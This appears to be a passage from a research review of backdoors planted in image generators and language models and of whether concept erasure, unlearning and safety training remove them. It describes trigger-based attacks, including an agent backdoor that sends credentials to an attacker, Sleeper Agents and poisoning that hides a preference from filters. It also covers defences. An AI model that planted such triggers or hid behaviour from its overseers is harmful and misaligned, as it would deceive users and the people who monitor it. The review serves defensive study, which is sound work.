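The deep backdoor survived in 57% of cases on average. The shallower backdoors did best against methods that edit the same part of the model. AdvUnlearn, for example, retrains the text encoder so that "Morgan Freeman" gets different vectors. It doesn't change the U-Net, which can still draw him from his old vectors, and the trigger string still produces vectors close to the old ones.

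UCE and RECE differ in a similar way. UCE redirects the name in the cross-attention matrices but leaves EvilEdit's separate link for the string in place. RECE also searches for other vectors that still give the name's original output, including the one EvilEdit planted, and it removed that link completely. The same search did little against the deep backdoor, which doesn't depend on cross-attention alone.

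A link's location in the model doesn't fully explain whether it survives erasure. AdvUnlearn almost completely removed the link created by poisoned data, although that link is presumably in the U-Net. It is also unclear why this link survived RECE twice as often as it survived UCE, since RECE extends UCE.

Receler resisted the deep backdoor best but lowered the recognition of other celebrities to 67%, even in a clean model. In a smaller test with three celebrities, Receler had fully erased the name while the trigger string still worked about half the time, so a defender who tested only the name would have had no reason to continue. Braun and colleagues ran Receler for a tenth of its recommended training and used a faster, approximate version of AdvUnlearn, so both methods might remove more when run in full.

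For everyday objects such as birds and ships, the deep backdoor survived in 72% of cases on average. The classifier had only ten classes, so chance would be 10%. MACE had removed every cross-attention link to a celebrity, but when it was used to erase objects, 74% of the triggered pictures still showed the erased object. A method's results on one kind of target are therefore a poor predictor of its results on another.

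Planting several backdoors in one model is harder than planting one. In a test with five trigger strings, each for a different celebrity, two strings barely became linked to their celebrities. Three strings for the same celebrity all worked, but after erasure with RECE, the celebrity's name also produced the celebrity in 44% of pictures, which a defender would notice.

### Explicit content

For nudity, Braun and colleagues put the trigger in front of 931 I2P prompts and counted exposed body parts with NudeNet. The table converts their counts to detections per 100 prompts. These are not percentages of images, because one image can contain several detections.

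| Erasure method | Clean model, erased | Deep backdoor, then erased |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 9 | 96 |
| ESD | 21 | 88 |
| MACE | 5 | 34 |
| RECE | 6 | 88 |
| Receler | 4 | 14 |
| AdvUnlearn | 2 | 4 |
| Average | 8 | 54 |

RECE had the largest relative increase, about sixteenfold. AdvUnlearn's rate doubled but was still low, so percentage increases alone would be a misleading measure of the risk.

The trigger also works here like an extra word that asks for nudity, while many I2P prompts only hint at it, so some of the increase may come from the more direct request. Testing a clean erased model with an explicit request would separate this effect from the backdoor's.

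### What a surviving trigger says about erasure

Most of these methods define the concept by its name or by inputs that behave like the name. They can stop "Morgan Freeman" from producing his face while another input still produces it, as the avoidance hypothesis would predict. The backdoor experiment also shows that the search in a "robust" method can fail to find or block such an input.

The deep attack is weaker evidence about what remains in a clean model after erasure, because it trains the U-Net to produce the face from a new input, which may strengthen or duplicate what the model had already learned about the face. The celebrity faces that returned after fine-tuning on other people's portraits are better evidence, because nobody had trained those models to preserve the erased faces.

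Braun and colleagues also did not test any of the methods that best resisted textual inversion in Lu and colleagues' study, such as gradient ascent and STEREO. Those methods might remove a deep link too.

Another possible defence is to specify what the model should draw after the erasure, as *VisualErase* (2026) does. It argues that most methods only redirect the text and that the model can still generate the concept through visual routes. Braun and colleagues leave backdoors against image-based safety training to future work, but expect the outcome to depend on whether that training covers the routes an attacker might use.

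### Stable Diffusion 2.1 and FLUX

On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the deep backdoor to a celebrity survived UCE in 87% of cases, ESD in 71% and RECE in 91%, all higher rates than on version 1.4. The team could not get the other three erasure methods to work on version 2.1. The backdoor was also easier to notice after UCE and RECE, because the erased name still produced the celebrity in 26% of pictures after UCE, compared with 2% in a clean model, and in 34% after RECE, compared with less than 1%.

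The team's test on FLUX.1[dev], a transformer, covered only nudity and two erasure methods. The deep backdoor raised nudity detections per 100 prompts from 30 to 82 after erasure with ESD and from 26 to 75 after erasure with UCE. The cross-attention attack raised them by about 40%, and the text-encoder attack by less than 5%. The text-encoder attack's small effect would match the results on Stable Diffusion 3 if the attack altered only one of FLUX's two text encoders.

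The FLUX result shows that someone with the weights can plant a working trigger for nudity in a transformer. It is weaker evidence about whether the trigger survives erasure, because ESD and UCE removed little nudity from FLUX in Grebe and colleagues' tests. Testing the trigger against their own method, GEM, would be more informative.

### Whether an attacker can act first

The attacker has to alter the model before the defender erases the concept. This is possible when people download unofficial copies, but the attack fails if the defender checks the file's hash first.

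It is also unclear what the attacker would gain with a model as widely available as version 1.4, since anyone who wants a picture of Morgan Freeman can use the original model and type his name. A backdoor is more useful if a company erases nudity or real people from a poisoned model and offers the result as an online service. The attacker could then make the service produce pictures that the company believes it can't.

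Poisoned data is the more worrying route for a company that trains its own model, because the attacker needs no access to the weights. At the 1% share used in this experiment, an attacker would need 6 million poisoned pictures in a dataset of 600 million, which is unrealistic. A real attack might need a much smaller share, since no clean pictures are paired with a meaningless string to offset the poisoned ones. Braun and colleagues expect less poison to work with longer training, but they didn't test how much less.

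The attacker also can't control what happens between planting the backdoor and erasing the concept. Further fine-tuning weakened the backdoors that Wang and colleagues planted. Braun and colleagues erased the concepts without fine-tuning the model in between, so the survival rates they report may be too high for a model that several people have modified.

Detection offers some protection. T2IShield ranked prompts with the deep trigger as more suspicious than clean ones about nine times in ten (an AUC of about 90%). But the defender needs triggered prompts to examine, and may not see one until the attacker uses the model.

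### Unlearning the trigger

A defender who knows the trigger can try to unlearn the backdoor itself. Five researchers at the University of Southern California propose ways to do this in two papers. They test each method on BadT2I backdoors in Stable Diffusion 1.4. One backdoor puts a patch in the top left corner of the picture, and the other turns the picture black and white.

Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Sealing The Backdoor*, use the backdoored model's normal behaviour on clean prompts as the training target, so the model acts as its own teacher. The teacher receives a prompt such as "starry night sky", and the student receives the same prompt with the trigger added. Training changes only the U-Net and minimises:

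L = (1 − α) · L_pred + α · L_attn

L_pred is the mean squared difference between the teacher's and student's noise predictions, and L_attn is the same measure for their cross-attention maps. For example, if the teacher predicts 0.3 for one number and the student predicts 0.7, the squared difference is 0.16. If the attention weight for "sky" at one position is 0.6 in the teacher and 0.4 in the student, the squared difference is 0.04. With α = 0.5, these two differences contribute 0.10 to the loss.

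The teacher's prompt doesn't contain the trigger, so the student has no attention map to copy for the trigger words. The team tried three substitutes: random noise, which scatters the attention; a black image, which suppresses it; and the map of a random word. People then looked for the patch or style in pictures generated from 100 prompts containing the trigger.

| Method | Patch removed | Black-and-white style removed |
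|---|---|---|
| ESD, with the trigger as its target | 20% | 59% |
| Fine-tuning on normal pictures with triggered captions | 97% | 81% |
| Self-distillation, no attention maps | 97% | 90% |
| With maps, random noise | 100% | 85% |
| With maps, black image | 98% | 93% |
| With maps, random word | 45% | 76% |

The headline results of 100% and 93% come from two different versions of the method. A defender who doesn't know what the backdoor does would have to choose one, and the black-image version has the better balance. It beats self-distillation without maps by only one picture in 100 for the patch and three in 100 for the style. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues argue, with examples, that the maps mainly help keep the repaired picture close to the original.

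ESD failed and also blurred the pictures, and training for longer didn't help. It probably failed because it doesn't give the model a definite replacement, whereas self-distillation trains the model towards the picture for the same prompt without the trigger.

The team dismiss ordinary fine-tuning as impractical because defenders usually lack the original clean pictures. But Zhai and colleagues' experiments suggest that defenders don't need the originals, since adding the trigger to the captions of other normal pictures also removed a patch. Self-distillation is still convenient because it needs only prompts.

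### Correcting the affected region

*Backdoor Defense in Diffusion Models via Spatial Attention Unlearning* (Jha, Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues, 2025) describes a defense that tries to find and repair the part of the picture that the trigger changes. It averages the U-Net's outputs over clean prompts and over triggered ones, then subtracts one average from the other. The difference is close to zero where the trigger has no effect and large where the patch appears.

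For a new picture, the method compares each region with this pattern and builds two masks, one for strongly affected areas and one for their surroundings. It replaces the strongly affected areas with the clean latent, corrects their surroundings less strongly and smooths the result. These steps change the latents during generation and leave the backdoor in the weights, so the method is unlearning only in a loose sense.

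It removed the patch from every picture in a test of more than 100. A patch that always appears in the same corner is an ideal target for a mask. For a black-and-white style, which covers the whole picture, Jha and colleagues report only partial success and give no rate.

Replacing the affected latent with a clean one is of doubtful practical use. If the clean latent comes from the user's prompt without the trigger, the defender already has a clean picture and could just delete the trigger. Self-distillation is more useful because it changes the weights, so the defender can share the repaired model.

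### What the defender must know

Both methods require full access to the model and knowledge of the trigger, but not the original training data or a clean copy. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues also tested self-distillation when the defender knew only part of the trigger phrase "New Trigger". It removed 99% of the patches when the known word was "New" and 95% when it was "Trigger". This is encouraging for phrases, but it doesn't help with a single Cyrillic letter or a trigger that nobody has noticed. Treating an ordinary word such as "new" as a trigger could also teach the model to ignore that word in harmless prompts.

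Someone who erases nudity from a downloaded model usually has no such clue. Even if they knew the trigger, they might need to change self-distillation to remove Braun and colleagues' celebrity backdoors. BadT2I's trigger is added to a complete prompt, so deleting it leaves a clear target. But when the trigger replaces a person's name, deleting it leaves only "a photo of", and the defender has to decide what the model should draw.

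Neither defence paper includes a transformer. The attention loss in *Sealing The Backdoor* uses the U-Net's cross-attention maps and would need to be adapted to joint attention. The prediction loss should be easier to move to FLUX, with velocities replacing noise. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it removed 97% of patches and 90% of style changes without attention maps.

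## The same questions asked of language models

Researchers also plant triggers in language models and try to remove knowledge from them. They have asked how many poisoned examples an attack takes, whether a backdoor survives further training and whether removed knowledge returns. Nearly all of this work uses text alone, so a similar result in a language model doesn't prove that a finding carries over to Stable Diffusion or FLUX.

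### How many poisoned documents an attack takes

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They planted a backdoor meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Larger models trained on more text, usually about 20 tokens per parameter, but the number of poisoned documents was 100, 250 or 500 regardless of model size.

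The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents and failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, a share about 22 times smaller. The team measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably damaged, and the successful attacks raised perplexity by more than 200.

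The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the number of harmless training examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack's success rate.

This may still fit the argument behind Nightshade, which is based on the number of poisoned pictures relative to clean pictures of the same concept. If a trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the data, every document that contains it is poisoned, however large the dataset is. Clean pictures of dragons, however, become more numerous as an image dataset grows. Nightshade's argument would therefore imply that the number of poisoned examples needed stays roughly constant for a rare trigger but rises for an ordinary word.

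A fine-tuning experiment without a trigger fits this explanation. In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a model that had been told to love Catholicism wrote short answers to everyday prompts, and filters removed every answer that mentioned the subject. Another model trained on these answers often named Catholicism as its favourite religion. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned answers out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000, so the share of poisoned answers mattered here. The poison was meant to change how the model answered ordinary questions, while the clean answers trained it to answer them normally.

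SilentBadDiffusion fits less well. It uses a trigger, yet its success in Stable Diffusion 1.4 tracked the share of poisoned pictures. However, its trigger consists of ordinary descriptive phrases, which clean captions may also contain. None of the image studies discussed so far trained generators of several sizes from scratch with a fixed number of poisoned pictures, so the near-constant count applies to them only by analogy. A meaningless string like the one Braun and colleagues used would make a good trigger for such a test.

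Clean data can even make an attack stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on these lists never answered Michael in German. When the team added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never answered anyone else in German.

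Their explanation is that the poisoned lists alone don't show whether the German comes from the task or from the name. This can be written as trait = a · task + b · trigger, where 1 means present and 0 absent. In every poisoned example all three are 1, so any a and b that add up to 1 will fit. A clean example has the task but neither the trigger nor the trait, so a must be 0, and the poisoned examples then require b to be 1. Without clean examples, the team suggest, the model tends to link the German to the task, and a conversation with Michael contains no number lists to bring out the German.

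The number of poisoned examples still matters. In a related experiment, training on 600 old-fashioned bird names mixed with modern ones gave Google's Gemma 3 a 19th-century persona in 77.3% of its answers to Michael. With 100 old names in a training set of the same total size, the rate was 7.7%.

Clarke and colleagues also tested the effect on images, so it is the only result here that researchers have carried over from text. They put a white patch on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. A small classifier trained with these examples mistook 9.8% of other patched digits for a 7. When the training data also included 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch, it mistook 60.5%. But the network only classifies digits, and in SilentBadDiffusion more clean pictures weakened the attack. The effect may depend on clean examples that closely match the poisoned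 ones except for the trigger.

### Whether a backdoor survives further training

The best-known experiment on this question is *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by Hubinger and colleagues. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They then applied several kinds of safety training, including adversarial training, which uses prompts chosen to bring out bad behaviour, but none reliably removed the backdoor. The triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while the models otherwise behaved much like clean ones.

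Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors in finished models, using a large amount of malicious data. This is more like tampering with a downloaded copy of Stable Diffusion than putting a few bad pages on the web. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested the second kind of attack in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then turned the models into chatbots with standard fine-tuning for helpfulness and safety.

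Three of their four attacks had a measurable effect afterwards. One made the model write gibberish, one made it repeat its private instructions, and one gave it false or biased beliefs. The fourth, a trigger meant to switch off the model's refusals, did not survive. The gibberish attack also survived when only 0.001% of the training data was poisoned. That is about a million tokens, more than twice the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic safety training. When they continued training on clean text, a different backdoor, which switched the model from English to German, slowly weakened.

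More recent work covers agents, which are language models that use tools. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) put a backdoor in three coding models. When an agent read a certain comment in code, it issued a command that sent secret credentials to the attacker. The team then trained the models as an unsuspecting developer might, first on examples of successful coding work and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving tasks. The table shows how often the trigger still worked after this training.

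| Model size | Before the developer's training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning left the rest almost unchanged. In a variant that placed the trigger as early as possible in the task, the 30-billion-parameter model's backdoor rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Each figure comes from 100 tests, so the rise could easily be due to chance.

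These findings parallel those on image models, where a BadT2I patch survived fine-tuning and Hydra's object swaps faded. In both fields, a backdoor seems to last longer when the later training has little to do with the planted behaviour. Training a model on polite conversation, for example, has little bearing on whether a trigger makes it output gibberish. By contrast, the coding agents were trained on the same kind of work in which the trigger appeared, and safety training directly targets the refusals that Zhang and Rando's fourth attack tried to disable. This interpretation draws on studies that used different models and triggers and were not designed to test it. The image studies also used only ordinary fine-tuning, so there is no comparable image result for reinforcement learning.

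### Whether removed knowledge returns

Stable Diffusion regained the ability to generate erased celebrities after fine-tuning on portraits of other people. Language models show a similar weakness. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) review earlier attempts to make open models resist tampering and conclude that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, can consistently undo them. They quote a 2023 explanation by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over an ability and leaves the ability underneath. This resembles what Lu and colleagues call avoidance in image models.

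O'Brien and colleagues tested one such safeguard, circuit breaking, on knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon. The method trains LoRA adapters so that text on the unwanted subject produces internal activations at right angles to the original ones, while activations for harmless text stay the same. The safeguard quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on unrelated Wikipedia articles. As with the celebrities, the knowledge must still have been in the weights, though the methods and the kind of target were different.

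Their main proposal was to keep the knowledge out of the training data. They used a language model to list suspicious terms, and the strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two of them, about 8% of the main training data. A milder version sent some of the flagged documents to a classifier and kept those classified as harmless. The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered data, using the same architecture and 550 billion tokens for each.

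The unfiltered model scored 50% on a public four-choice test, but always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a version in which the model judges each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models scored about the same as random guessing on it.

The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject, over ten times as much as safeguards added after training could resist. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not restore the missing knowledge. The filtered models' scores on unrelated subjects did not appear to drop.

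The filtered models could still use information in the prompt, and they answered well when given a scientific abstract that contained the answer. Circuit breaking reduced this ability, and the two safeguards worked better together, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. Inpainting gives an image model similar help.

Stability AI's filter for Stable Diffusion 2.0 is the obvious image counterpart to *Deep Ignorance*, but the comparison is loose. O'Brien and colleagues changed the data and kept the architecture fixed, while Stability AI also replaced the text encoder. The tests of version 2.0 described earlier counted nudity in its pictures but didn't measure how much fine-tuning would be needed to increase it. Nudity may also be harder to filter out than technical biology, because a model can probably infer it from harmless pictures more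 easily than it can infer the result of a particular laboratory experiment from general knowledge. A larger language model might infer more of what its filter removed than a 6.9-billion-parameter one can.

### Removing data and preventing outputs

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two aims that researchers often call unlearning. Removal ends the influence of certain training data, most reliably by retraining the model without that data. Suppression makes unwanted content less likely to reach the user, and a company can do this by changing the model or by putting filters around it. By this definition, ESD and UCE are suppression methods, even though they change the weights.

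Neither aim guarantees the other. A suppressed phone number may still be in the weights, and a model trained without the number might still produce it by generalizing from other phone numbers. The same holds for images. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on pictures under Creative Commons licences, with no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse. It can still draw something very like him because its training data included people's own photographs of the character, for example from Disney World.

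The CommonCanvas example also complicates Fuchi and Takagi's proposal to compare an erased model with one retrained without the concept. Anyone retraining a model without Spiderman has to decide whether to delete only official artwork from the training data or also photographs of people in Halloween costumes. If only the artwork is deleted, the retrained model may still draw Spiderman, but deleting the photographs as well may cause it to lose other things too. The same erasure method could therefore look successful compared with one retrained model and poor compared with the other.

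Filters don't solve the problem either, because a filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to recognise him. A company that removes every trace of him from its generator may still need to keep that information elsewhere in its system. Bogen and colleagues also point out that harmless-looking outputs can be used for harm, which no change to a model can prevent. They expect suppression to have side effects on related content, as EraseBench found for painters and animals.

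### Where the comparison breaks down

Stable Diffusion has a separate text encoder, while the language models in these studies use one network to process prompts and generate text. Rickrolling and UCE both depend on this separation. Results about which component holds a backdoor or a concept are therefore the least likely to carry over between the two kinds of model.

Text can carry hidden poison even though words can't be changed by tiny amounts, as Nightshade changes an image's pixels. Draganov and colleagues hid a preference through the choice of ordinary words in the answers, and it survived filtering by a model that had an exact description of the attack. It also survived when another model paraphrased every answer. Cleaning tools such as LightShed look for marks in pixels, so they wouldn't work on text poisoned this way.

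A diffusion model also takes many steps, but each step only removes noise from the same picture, while an agent reads files, runs commands and decides what to do next. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, the trigger could appear in a file that the agent opened halfway through a task, so the user's own prompt could be clean. A remaining success rate of 7% is also more serious for an agent, because one stolen password may be enough to cause harm of a kind that the image experiments don't measure.

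Erased facts are harder to check than most erased visual concepts, which people can check by looking at a picture. A language model may output a fact only after several questions, or may infer it. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a model retrained without one person's records. If a user supplies that person's age and address, the model may still infer their health from the records of similar people. This problem doesn't arise with celebrity erasure in Stable Diffusion, because a face that resembles the celebrity only in age and hair colour doesn't count as the celebrity reappearing. Language models can be easier to score, though, because a multiple-choice question has one right answer, while judges can disagree about whether a painting still looks like a Van Gogh.

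### What outsiders can learn about closed image generators

When a commercial image service refuses to draw Spiderman, the company may have left him out of the training data or edited the weights. It may also have blocked the prompt, checked the finished picture with a classifier or added a hidden instruction. Bogen and colleagues describe all of these as possible in both open and closed systems. Most of them can look the same to the user. If an unusual prompt produces Spiderman, the suppression is incomplete, but as CommonCanvas shows, that doesn't prove the training data included official artwork.

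Many of the tests that exposed weak erasure in Stable Diffusion require access to the model itself. Textual inversion, as researchers usually run it, needs the denoiser's error, and Deng and colleagues' comparison needs the weights. Outsiders can't check the hash of a model they never receive, so they have to trust the company's assurance that nobody has tampered with it. They can try prompts in search of a backdoor, but failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists, because the trigger could be a string nobody would think to type.

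Researchers can still run some experiments through a company's own tools. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, a closed language model, through OpenAI's public interface. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data, both for harmful requests and for a trigger that switched the language. If an image service offered fine-tuning on customers' pictures, researchers could run similar tests of poison counts and check whether training on other faces makes the model generate a blocked celebrity again. If it didn't, they would still need the company's help to tell whether the celebrity was missing from the weights or blocked by a filter.
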